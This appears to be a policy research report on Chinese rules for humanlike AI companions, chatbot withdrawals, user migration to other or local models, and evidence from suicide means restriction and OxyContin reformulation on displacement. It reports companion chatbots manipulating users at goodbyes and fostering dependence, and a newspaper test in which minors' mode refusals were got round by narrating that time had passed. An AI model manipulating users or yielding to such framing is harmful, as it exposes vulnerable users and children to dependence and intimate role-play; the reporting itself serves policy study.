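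Adults may still have an AI partner. But providers may not generate content that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide or self-harm. They also may not flatter users so heavily that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop at once and may not try to prolong the conversation. This rule seems to cover some of the manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas found on popular companion apps.

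The crisis rules go further than OpenAI's. Providers must collect details of an emergency contact or guardian when users sign up. If a user shows extreme distress, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If there are clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact, even if the user is an adult. This could save someone whose family suspects nothing, but it also gives people who want to hide their suicidal thoughts a strong reason to go elsewhere.

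Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a restricted mode in which a guardian can receive safety alerts, see an overview of use, block characters and limit spending. Anyone wrongly classed as a minor must have a way to appeal.

The Measures also give older people some extra protection, but they do not create a separate category for adults with conditions such as psychosis or severe depression. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose also considering a person's mental state. Their proposal would fit the evidence on delusions better, but providers would then have to judge their users' mental health, and the open-weight models tested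 by Aquilina and colleagues often did this badly.

Two articles matter to people who lose a companion chatbot. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat records. Article 20 requires providers to give notice before a service ends, or to announce the closure promptly if advance notice is impossible. Neither article sets a minimum notice period or requires a file format that another service can read.

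Providers must complete a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, and again if it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for these assessments and refuse or remove apps that break the rules, which should make unregulated companions harder to find. Fines are limited to 200,000 yuan even when someone has come to harm, a small amount for a large company, but regulators can also order a service to stop.

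All these duties fall on companies that serve the public or distribute apps. As worded, the Measures impose no duties on someone who runs a model at home for their own use, and no company has to call that person's emergency contact.

### Three withdrawals and the services that stayed

Several large general-purpose chatbots had let users create their own characters, including lovers, dead relatives and pets. Three of them withdrew the feature. The terms below come from notices and press reports collected in *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

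| Chatbot | Companions withdrawn | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | Save chats beforehand; they disappeared from view at the closure |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | 10 or 15 July (reports differ) | Copy or export chats beforehand; access ended with the feature |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | View and save chats until 15 October, then lose access to them |

Doubao's closure was public knowledge by 4 July, 11 days in advance. Yuanbao closed its feature two weeks before the Measures took effect, so the new rules on notice and data copies did not yet apply.

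The Measures do not ban user-made companions as such. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blamed the withdrawals on compliance costs and uncertain legal risk in an interview with National Business Daily (宋 and 温, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, 2026). He said the definition of continuing emotional interaction was so vague that some companies preferred closing the feature to risking a violation. Commercial motives are also plausible, since Doubao had introduced paid features for office work in late June. Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing does not prove the Measures caused any particular withdrawal.

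Dedicated companion apps such as Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao kept operating, with changes. ByteDance owns both Maoxiang, which is built for role-play, and Doubao, a general assistant. In Doubao's notice, ByteDance suggested Maoxiang to people who wanted to create new characters, but it did not promise to transfer anyone's existing companion.

Adults whose companion chatbot closed had no safer version to stay with. As with Character.AI's ban, the effect on them depends on how many moved elsewhere and how many stopped using companion chatbots.

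### Age checks in the first weeks

The protections for minors were patchy at the start. On 14 July, the day before the deadline, the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily published 何's test of ten companion apps, *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026). All ten had a mode for minors, but only two verified identity and none fully blocked intimate role-play. Some characters in these modes refused to be the tester's boyfriend, then agreed after the tester wrote into the story that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. In Maoxiang's mode for minors, a character accepted the role of father and told the tester to confide only in him.

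The situation had changed a little by 16 July, when the newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报) published its own check, *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026). Maoxiang's mode for minors now blocked conversations with the characters the reporter tried. Xingye shut minors out from 10pm to 6am, and Zhumengdao limited them to 40 minutes a day. However, new users could start using any of the three apps without proving their age. When the reporter told a Maoxiang character that they were 13, a warning appeared, but the reporter could close it and keep chatting.

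Teenagers had a reason to hide their age. One told Beijing Daily that after they chose "under 18", the characters they had talked to for a long time vanished from their page and they could not undo the choice. Others discussed online how to register with a parent's identity card.

Six weeks after the Measures took effect, Beijing News described a pupil in her last year of junior high school who had used the same app for two years and nine months and had three adult accounts and one minor's account on it (新京报's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026)). The adult accounts mostly offered her romances and had no time limit. She is only one case, but she shows that a determined teenager could avoid the limits on minors' accounts without a local model or even another app. A fall in the number of registered minors would therefore be weak evidence of how many had stopped.

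The number of children affected could be very large. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese schoolchildren, in which over 60% had used AI and nearly half turned to it when something troubled them. Those figures include general chatbots as well as companion apps.

### What users did next

Yuan and colleagues studied the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social network also known as Xiaohongshu. They ran 55 keyword searches for posts from 10 April to 10 August and found 4,035 with images. An open-weight model, running on the researchers' own machines, classified 1,556 of these as relevant. Its classifications matched the researchers' for 94.5% of the 200 posts they checked. The researchers then sampled 120 of the relevant posts and analysed the 89 that were still online, with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. They paraphrased all quotations to protect users' privacy,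 so the remarks below are not the users' exact words.

The study identifies the routes people took but does not estimate how common each one was. RedNote's users are mostly young and urban, the people who posted chose to do so, and some commenters may never have had a companion. The researchers generally could not confirm anyone's age or health, or whether a move had worked. The data are also most limited for the period after the closures, when people would have settled into a new chatbot or given up, because 14 of the 34 posts sampled from that period had disappeared.

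Some users kept their old accounts, watched for announcements and hoped the company would restore the companion. One commenter advised others to try a transfer but keep the original in case access came back.

Others moved to another hosted service. They copied over character descriptions, instructions, chat histories, pictures and voice recordings, and some first asked the companion to summarise its personality and their shared memories. One user worried that the new service might also remove its companions or change its model, which was a reasonable fear since all Chinese companion services faced the same rules.

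A third group tried to rebuild their companions, either by connecting their own software to a company's model or by running a model locally. When one user recommended rebuilding locally, another replied that they had no computer. A third user suggested saving the records now and rebuilding later. Doubao's users had until 15 October to save their chats, after which they would lose access to them.

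Finally, some users gave up and deleted the app, cancelled their subscriptions or refused to buy anything more from the company. One wrote about saying goodbye and relying on themselves from then on, but commenters urged them to keep campaigning.

Other users made moving both easier and harder. They shared export tools, tutorials and settings, and a community member helped one person sort and save their chat history. This help reduces the skill newcomers need, so displacement may rise as a community gains experience. But some people called those who moved to Maoxiang traitors. Others wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews to pressure ByteDance, and Maoxiang's existing users objected that this would hurt innocent people. Estimates of switching difficulty based on money and equipment leave out this disapproval from fellow users.

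### Renting a model and running one

People who talked about rebuilding a companion "themselves" could mean two different things. One is renting access to a model through a programming interface. The user's own software stores the character and chat history, sends them to a company's servers with each new message, and displays the reply. A modest device is enough because the company does the computing, usually for a fee.

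The user then controls the records and the look of the app, but the company still controls the model. One RedNote commenter warned that a companion built this way could disappear again if the company withdrew access. The company can also change the model, and may be able to read messages and block some of them. However, it may not know that its customer is talking to a "husband" rather than testing software, so the two-hour reminders and the call to an emergency contact will probably be missing. A person in danger could therefore lose most of the protections without gaining much privacy.

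A user who runs a model locally also controls the model itself. No supplier can withdraw it, but the user has to provide the hardware and maintain the software. One user with a local setup said on RedNote that it was poor at sending messages unprompted, and that recreating the familiar emotional exchanges took work. Companion apps often have the character write first, for instance to say good morning. A local model generates text only when a program prompts it, so the user needs extra software to imitate this.

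### Why a moved companion could feel like a stranger

Several people who moved a companion to a new app said it was no longer the same. Memory was a common complaint. A language model does not retain earlier conversations, so the app has to select old material and add it to the model's input before each reply. A new app may select badly or have room for less. Some services stored the imported history but did not use it when it was relevant. One companion referred to events that had never happened.

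A companion's manner could also change in a transfer, because a new model can produce different behavior from the same character description. One user said the loving words were still there but the warmth had gone, and another said that moving the companion felt like losing their lover for a second time. Some transfers succeeded. One person could still talk naturally with their companion about details from earlier conversations, and another felt that theirs had returned after they rebuilt the character, the model and the shared memories together.

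A disappointing copy could reduce harm or add to it. Someone who finds the new companion cold may use it less, which lowers *c* even if its replies are no safer, but others may grieve again or keep searching. One user whose transfer had gone badly was trying characters that other people had made, while still checking whether the transferred companion remembered their past.

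## Suicide prevention by restricting access to means

Nobody could count how many former users of Doubao or Character.AI found a substitute, because no record follows people from one chatbot to another. Suicide researchers have an easier job. National death records cover everyone, so someone who turns to a different method still appears in the total. (Anyone who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the US, or ring Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.)

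Many people used to expect that restricting one method of suicide would save nobody. They thought suicide resulted from strong inner motives, so a person who could not use one method would use another. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, explains that this belief led the criminologist Ronald Clarke to study suicide in the 1980s. Such displacement is hard to prove or rule out in crime, and suicide looked like the hardest case. Clarke and his colleague Pat Mayhew argued that if opportunity affected even suicide, it should also affect crime, most of which "seems less deeply motivated".

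### British coal gas

British homes once ran on poisonous coal gas, but the supply gradually became safe in the 1960s and 1970s as natural gas replaced it. Clarke and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that suicides in England and Wales then fell suddenly, while they kept rising in most other European countries. The table combines their totals for 1963 and 1975 with their figures for 1958 and 1977, as cited by Lester. The 1963 split between gas and other methods comes from Clarke and Mayhew's statement that gas accounted for 40% of suicides that year.

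| Year | Suicides by gas | By all other methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2,637 | 2,661 | 5,298 |
| 1963 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 | 5,714 |
| 1975 | almost none | almost 3,693 | 3,693 |
| 1977 | 8 | 3,936 | 3,944 |

The estimate of displacement depends heavily on the starting year. Between 1958 and 1977, gas suicides fell by 2,629 and other suicides rose by 1,275, or 48% of the fall. Between 1963 and 1975, the rise in other suicides equaled only about 12% of the fall in gas suicides. The later start is probably fairer. From 1958 to 1963, other suicides rose by about 770 while gas suicides fell by only about 350, so more than half of that rise must have had another cause. But 1963 has the highest total in the table, so starting there may understate displacement.

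Unemployment could be one of the other causes. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by other methods from 1955 to 1980. Two series that both rise over 25 years will often correlate closely, but the correlation was still 0.70 for 1964 to 1974. If unemployment explains part of the increase, fewer people switched methods than the table suggests.

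The totals also hide differences between groups. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell among men and women of every age as the gas became less toxic. Suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor the work of voluntary agencies could have produced the pattern.

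*Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) later analysed each method separately, using age-adjusted rates for 1950 to 1975. Among women and younger men, a rise in fatal overdoses offset part of the benefit. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly and suicides by every other method fell. Doctors prescribed the drugs most often involved to older men more than to younger ones, so access to a substitute was not enough to make people use it.

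Other countries had mixed results. In *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, Lim and colleagues (2021) compare suicide rates before and after the gas became safer. The rate for other methods rose by 28% in England and Wales and by 57% in Scotland, where the overall rate fell by only about 10%. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew argue that suicides by other methods were rising anyway in Scotland and the Netherlands, which masked the benefit. Lester's analyses supported this for Scotland but found signs of displacement in the Netherlands.

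The reverse happened when gas first spread through British homes. According to *Suicide epidemics*, the rate of gas suicide among men in England and Wales rose by 7.4 per 100,000 between 1919 and 1935, while the rate for all other methods fell by only 0.9. The Great Depression may account for some of the increase, but it seems that few of these men would otherwise have used another method. A dangerous new option can therefore cause additional deaths as well as replace deaths by other methods, which is also the worry about unrestricted models.

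### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998, a British law limited how much paracetamol, a common painkiller, a shop could sell in one pack. Unlike the complete removal of coal gas from homes, the law only made one method less convenient, since someone determined to buy more could go to another shop. It is therefore a good test of how much inconvenience alone can reduce suicides.

The longest evaluation, led by Keith Hawton, appears in Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*. The researchers used quarterly deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009 to compare deaths after the law with the number expected if the earlier trend had continued. They estimated 17 fewer deaths a quarter (95% interval 9 to 25), or 765 fewer over about 11 years, a fall of 43%. A more cautious calculation, which assumed that deaths would not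 have kept rising without the law, gave a fall of 36%.

Non-fatal overdoses did not fall. Hospital visits for paracetamol overdoses in Oxford averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 afterwards. Earlier work by the same group had found that people took smaller overdoses after the change. Many people may therefore have still taken an overdose, but a smaller one that they survived.

Researchers disagree about whether the law caused the fall in deaths. In *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan and colleagues (2007) compared paracetamol deaths with wider trends in fatal poisoning and found little evidence that the law was responsible. In a commentary, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, Buckley and Gunnell (2007) wrote that readers might well find this puzzling, since average annual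 deaths had dropped from 212 to 154.

The longer evaluation partly addresses Morgan and colleagues' objection. Deaths from other drugs also fell after 1998, by 25%, but they did not drop suddenly when the law took effect, as paracetamol deaths did. However, the sudden drop no longer appeared when the researchers moved the starting date back nine months, to when the new packs began to reach shops. Studies in Scotland have found no effect on deaths. The law probably saved lives in England and Wales, but the estimate of 765 is uncertain.

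Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith could not measure how many people switched to another method. Suicides by all methods fell over the same years, but many people could still have switched if something else was also lowering the total.

### Barriers at bridges and similar places

A barrier at one bridge doesn't change access to others, so displacement should be easy. *The effectiveness of structural interventions at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Spittal and colleagues, 2013), an influential meta-analysis, pooled nine studies of barriers and safety nets and found considerable displacement. Suicides fell by 86% at the protected sites and rose by 44% at nearby ones, for a net fall of 28%.

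Later research has not supported the 44% figure. It came largely from a study of one bridge in Toronto, where suicides at nearby bridges rose by 63% in the first years after the barrier was built. The same researchers later found a 20% fall over a longer period, according to *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges*. They suspected that news coverage had caused the temporary rise.

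Pirkis also worked on the newest meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025), which covers 17 studies, including three of railways. The figures below are for sites where restricting access was the only measure, and a rate ratio of 1 means no change.

| Where the suicides happened | Rate ratio after the restriction | 95% interval |
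|---|---|---|
| The protected site | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.38 |
| More distant sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76 to 1.29 |
| Sites of another or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.58 |
| All suicides by the same method | 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.92 |

Too and colleagues conclude that the displacement argument is "likely to be false". Their best evidence is the last row, because it includes people who went to a different site and still shows a fall of 23%. The other rows do not rule out some displacement, especially to other types of site. Most of the studies did not adjust fully for population growth or existing trends, which could make displacement look larger than it was.

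The meta-analysis found no clear change in suicides by all methods combined (ratio 0.97, interval 0.83 to 1.14). Frequently used sites account for only about 1% of suicides in Australia, so a barrier could prevent nearly every death at one site without visibly changing the total.

Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, reviewed 20 earlier reviews covering 179 studies. They are more cautious about displacement from protected sites but still cite the 44% figure. Their search ended three months before Too and colleagues published. They note that reviews of barriers repeatedly count the same few sites. They also rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, often because the reviewers had not registered a plan or listed the studies they excluded.

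### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

The largest falls in deaths followed restrictions on a very common and very dangerous method. In 1995 Sri Lanka had about 47 suicides per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. Most were pesticide poisonings. The government banned several of the most toxic products in 1995 and 1998, and by 2005 the overall suicide rate had fallen to 24 per 100,000. The country also adopted a national prevention strategy and improved the treatment of poisoning, so the bans may not account for the whole decline.

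A second round of pesticide bans between 2008 and 2011 gives better evidence on whether people switch to other methods. Knipe and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used police records to compare deaths in 2011 to 2015 with the trend over the previous decade. Between 2011 and 2015, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, while suicides by other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1, an increase about 5% as large as the fall. In 2015, there were an estimated 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the earlier trend predicted.

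After Sri Lanka banned highly hazardous pesticides, farmers could still buy other pesticides, and people in distress could still reach them. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) covers 79,780 people admitted to hospital for self-poisoning. After the bans, the share of these patients who had taken pesticides fell by 18%, and the death rate among pesticide patients fell by 67%.

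Bans on products of low toxicity did not reduce self-poisoning, and a larger share of patients died after the bans, probably because some people took something more dangerous instead. This is the clearest example in suicide prevention of a restriction that may have backfired.

### When young people switched

A switch to other methods can also offset the benefit for some groups while the national total falls. In the 1990s, rules on catalytic converters made British car exhaust less poisonous. *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation* (Amos et al., 2001) found that suicides by this method fell, most clearly after 1993, and that the overall suicide rate in England and Wales also fell. But the overall rate did not change among young men or young women, because more of them died by another method.

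Younger people also switched methods more than older men after the change in household gas. *Trends in solids/liquids poisoning suicide rates in Taiwan* lists six studies that found substitution, three of them among young people. Because these studies were chosen for finding substitution, they cannot show that young people switch more in general. Still, a national average could be falsely reassuring about chatbots, because people aged 18 to 21 are among the most likely to use them for mental-health advice.

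### Why many people do not switch

Restricting access to means may work partly because suicidal crises are often short. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* argues that a restriction can delay an attempt until the period of highest risk has passed. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* supports this, at least for overdoses. In interviews, most hospital patients said they had thought about the overdose only very briefly beforehand, and they often took what was already at home.

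A crisis that passes can come back, though. An Australian study of hospital records, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (2026), found that many people poisoned themselves again. The study supports smaller packs as a way to limit impulsive overdoses, but suggests that they would do little to prevent repeat poisonings and that preventing those requires care after the person leaves hospital.

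People in a crisis are also often ambivalent, wanting to live and to die at the same time. The best-known evidence is Seiden's 1978 study, *Where Are They Now?*, which tested the claim that people stopped at the Golden Gate Bridge would "just go elsewhere". It followed up 515 people stopped there between 1937 and 1971, and 184 people treated at a hospital after other suicide attempts. About 90% of the people stopped at the bridge had not died by suicide or violence, although their suicide rate was still higher than the general population's.

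Seiden's study refutes the idea that a person who has reached the point of an attempt will almost inevitably die by suicide. It does not directly test barriers, although campaigners often cite it as proof that they work. The people in the study were stopped by someone who intervened, and they may have gone on to get treatment, whereas a barrier stops a person without any human contact. They may also have been more hesitant than those who died. Because Seiden counted deaths, the study does not show how many people made another attempt and survived.

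Some people are attached to a particular method or place. Too and colleagues cite an earlier Australian study, which found that over 70% of those who died at frequently used sites lived more than 5 kilometres away. They suggest that people choose such places for their reputation or personal meaning and may not know of alternatives. The older men in the coal-gas study also did not switch to other available methods.

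When people switch methods, the new one may be less lethal. This matters most when the restriction removes an especially lethal method, as Sri Lanka's main bans did. A study that counts only deaths will then show little displacement even if many people switched, because more of them survived.

Friction works together with the other explanations. Having to go to a second shop might stop someone who is ambivalent and whose crisis will ease within hours, though it would hardly stop someone with a settled plan.

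### How much of this applies to chatbots

The table applies each explanation to someone who encounters a safeguard on a hosted chatbot. Nobody has tested these explanations directly on chatbot users, so the judgements rest on the evidence in earlier sections about how people switch and what they find.

| Why people may not switch, or may come to less harm | Another hosted chatbot | A local model |
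|---|---|---|
| The crisis is short | Weak, because switching can take a minute | Strong, unless the model is already installed |
| The person is ambivalent | Applies if they accept the help on offer | Applies, and setting up the model leaves time to reconsider |
| The person is attached to one option | Applies to some companion users | Applies to some companion users |
| The substitute is less dangerous | Depends on which chatbots they leave and join | Doubtful, especially for someone with delusions |
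| Switching takes effort | Weak | Strong the first time, then weak |

Because crises are short, the effort of switching protects people much more from a first move to a local model than from a move to Gemini or a role-play platform. This protection is weaker for harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a companion chatbot, because the person has plenty of time to install software while calm.

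Attachment to a chatbot can lead people to stay with a service or to leave it. Some GPT-4o users stayed to protest, while others moved their companion elsewhere. Someone who only wants an answer to one question has little attachment to any chatbot and can ask another.

A chatbot also plays a less direct part in a death than a physical method does, because it supplies conversation and information, and a person who gets a harmful reply still needs access to a means. Safer medicines and pesticides therefore protect people whichever chatbot they use, including those on local models. This indirect role also makes chatbot safeguards harder to evaluate. Gas accounted for 40% of suicides in England and Wales in 1963, so its removal was visible in the national total. The effect of one company's crisis response would almost certainly be too small to see there.

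Many chatbot safeguards, such as messages with a crisis line number, are more like a sign on a bridge that encourages people to call for help than like a barrier. Too and colleagues found only one eligible study of such encouragement on its own, which was not enough to pool. The strong results for barriers are therefore poor evidence for helpline messages and more relevant to refusals and bans.

Pedestrians can still cross a bridge that has a barrier, but restricting chatbots through refusals or a ban may take away a source of comfort. A person who gives up on a suicide method is safer, but the same isn't necessarily true of someone who stops using chatbots.

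The Sri Lankan bans suggest that chatbot restrictions are most likely to go wrong when they target the safer products. The successful bans removed the most dangerous pesticides, so most of what remained was safer. Restrictions on mainstream chatbots often do the reverse, because they apply to products that already have crisis responses and leave less protected ones available. If a company drives at-risk users away from a chatbot with crisis responses, the effect could resemble that of the bans on low-toxicity pesticides.

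The change in household gas avoided this problem because people went on cooking and heating their homes as before and had no reason to look for another supplier of the old gas. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is training it to respond better to suicidal or deluded users without ending the conversation, so they have little reason to leave.

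## Opioid reformulation and the harm-reduction argument

In August 2010, Purdue Pharma replaced its American painkiller OxyContin with a version that was hard to crush. Unlike the removal of poisonous gas from British homes, this safety change took away something that dependent users wanted. Misuse of OxyContin fell and heroin deaths rose, and several economists think the new pill caused both.

OxyContin contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone, which it releases over 12 hours. People who crushed the original version got the whole dose at once, which made the pill attractive to misuse and very dangerous. The reformulated version still relieved pain and cost the same, so patients who took it as prescribed lost nothing. People could still misuse it by swallowing too many pills.

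### Comparing states by earlier misuse

Self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, while the heroin death rate more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Those trends alone prove little, because states were also tightening their rules on prescribing. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) therefore compared states. If the reformulated pill led people to switch to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

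They measured earlier misuse with a national household survey covering 2004 to 2009. The share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Their basic model of the death rate in state *s* and year *t* is:

α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) × M(s)

The first term allows for lasting differences between states, and the second for anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as cheaper heroin. *M(s)* is the state's earlier misuse rate, so *δ(t)* shows how much more deaths had changed by year *t* in states with more misuse. The method assumes that without the new pill, heroin deaths would have followed the same trend in states with more misuse as in states with less. Nobody can test that directly, but before 2010 the levels and trends of heroin deaths in the two groups were almost identical.

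Soon after OxyContin was reformulated, heroin deaths began rising faster in states where misuse of the drug had been more common. For each additional percentage point of earlier misuse, OxyContin misuse fell by a further 0.8 points, and by 2013 there were about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The ratio of these figures is 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 for each point by which the new pill reduced misuse. A full point is a very large difference in earlier misuse between states. A more typical difference, about 0.23 points, is associated with 0.57 more heroin deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of about 1.06 before the reformulation.

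Alpert and colleagues also tested other explanations. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths once they accounted for OxyContin misuse. The result also held when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely. They calculate that the reformulated pill could explain as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. That figure is less secure because it depends on predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, which does not exist.

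Total overdose deaths showed no clear change. Alpert and colleagues conclude that substitution "completely unraveled" the benefit, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Most of their estimates suggested a small increase in total deaths, but they were too imprecise to rule out a modest fall.

### Timing and the supply of heroin

*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) uses monthly data to find when trends in oxycodone prescriptions and heroin deaths changed. Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin on 5 August 2010, without public notice. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising that month, and heroin deaths began rising steeply in September. Shipments of seven other opioids showed no similar break, so a general change in prescribing is an unlikely cause.

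They then sorted states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been high or low before the reformulation. In three of the groups, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly afterwards. In states where both had been high, combined deaths grew slightly faster. The difference between those states and the states with high oxycodone shipments but few heroin deaths was statistically significant. The reformulated pill may therefore have saved lives only where heroin was harder to get.

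Evans and colleagues write that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented nationwide, but their test shows only that there was no detectable change in the combined trend. They also acknowledge that the closure of Florida's clinics contributed to the later rise in heroin deaths, and estimate that it explains at most a quarter of the rise in states whose residents had used the clinics.

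### What happened after 2013

Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that the harm from the new pill grew over time. They estimate that the change added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017, more than doubling the rate they would otherwise have expected. Many people had expected the pill to do more good over time, as fewer people became dependent.

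Their explanation is that former OxyContin users enlarged the illegal market, and suppliers met the demand by adding fentanyl, a cheap and far more potent opioid. Dealers then mixed fentanyl into other drugs. Cocaine deaths also rose more in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common, mostly in deaths involving synthetic opioids, so some of the people who died may never have misused a painkiller.

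The break-even formula leaves out this kind of harm because it holds *c*, the harm at the destination, fixed and includes only the people the restriction affected. If displaced users make the destination more dangerous, *c* rises for them and for everyone already there. Something similar could happen with chatbots if users who leave the large companies provide the income that keeps a reckless role-play platform in business. But a larger platform could also afford moderators and would be easier for regulators to find.

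The 2017 estimate is less reliable than the one for 2013. Like the 80% figure, it relies on a hypothetical country with no earlier OxyContin misuse, and it implies that overdose deaths would have fallen gradually without the new pill. Powell and Pacula warn that this fall may result from extrapolating too far. Other differences between states over the seven years to 2017 could also have affected the results.

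### What critics dispute

*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) argues that the earlier studies overlooked generic oxycodone, which many OxyContin users could have taken instead, and that it was the generic pills that later led people to heroin. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, likewise found that users switched to a similar prescription opioid, Opana ER. If many people first switched to another pill, fewer went directly from OxyContin to heroin than the early papers suggested.

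Heroin use began to rise before 2010, as Compton and colleagues point out in a review that Alpert and colleagues discuss. But that earlier rise does not explain why deaths rose so much faster from late 2010.

Surveys of individuals show more favourable results. *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (2019) used the national household survey to compare people who had misused OxyContin with people who had misused other painkillers. Compared with the other group, the OxyContin group became less likely to misuse painkillers or start heroin after the reformulation. DiNardi found that adolescents in states where the rate of misuse had been one percentage point higher before the reformulation were 1.7 percentage points less likely to report ever using heroin afterwards.

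Household surveys tend to miss people who are homeless, in prison or dead, so they may leave out the people displacement harmed most. The new pill could also have protected teenagers who were not yet dependent while harming adults who were. Powell and Pacula's treatment data cast some doubt on the protection of teenagers, because heroin admissions also rose among people who had never been treated before in states where misuse had previously been more common.

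In 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted 20 to 7 that reformulated OxyContin had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. They did not find that it had reduced the overall risk, since people could still misuse it by mouth. Like a weak chatbot safeguard, the new pill offered a small benefit that displacement could easily cancel.

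### Few people switched, but they faced a much higher risk

In the national survey data that Evans and colleagues cite for 2010 to 2014, fewer than 1% of people who had recently used painkillers recreationally said they had ever tried heroin. But among people in treatment for OxyContin misuse, about a third said they had responded to the reformulated pill by switching drugs, and about 70% of those, or roughly 23% of the whole group, chose heroin. Alpert and colleagues report that only 3% had stopped misusing drugs.

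Evans and colleagues also estimate that 0.15% of people who misuse painkillers die of an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5% of people who use heroin. The formula from the Character.AI section turns these figures into a rough limit. If people who stop face no risk of overdose, and people who keep misusing painkillers face the same risk as before, the new pill saves lives as long as fewer than 43 people move to heroin for every 100 who stop.

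Among people in treatment, the ratio was far above that limit, with seven or eight switching to another drug for each one who stopped. They don't represent other users well, though, because a casual user who quit after 2010 would not have needed treatment. The limit also fell as fentanyl made heroin deadlier.

### What made the switch so costly

Three conditions seem to have mattered, and the evidence for them is uneven.

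Dependence gave people a strong reason to keep looking for opioids. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* cites research in which the odds of heroin use were about 40 times as high among people who abused or were dependent on painkillers. Some of this association must reflect other differences between the groups.

Heroin was also cheap and easy to get. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites a study in which the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008. By then some dealers took orders by telephone and sent a driver. The comparison of states with more and less heroin is the best evidence that supply mattered.

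Nobody offered treatment as part of the reformulation. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a study of West Virginia, suggests that restrictions may have diverted people with untreated opioid addiction to illegal drugs. Purdue gave no public notice, so clinics could not prepare. Treatment would plausibly have kept many people from switching to illegal drugs, but none of these studies compared places that offered it alongside the new pill with places that did not.

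A substitute can also be safer than the original. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* gives the example of people who replace sugary drinks with low-calorie ones.

Chatbot users meet these conditions to different degrees. Some users depend on their companion chatbots, and switching to another hosted chatbot is even easier than getting heroin was. But the new chatbot may be no worse than the old one, and nobody has chatbot figures equivalent to the 0.15% and 0.5%. The OxyContin comparison fits best when a company cuts off a dependent or delusional user without notice and the user moves to a permissive platform.

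### Evidence for harm reduction

Supporters of harm reduction conclude from cases like this one that some people will keep using drugs whatever the rules are, so services should make their use less dangerous and stay in contact with them. Alpert and colleagues similarly argue at the end of their paper that treatment and harm reduction remain more effective than restrictions when a close substitute is available.

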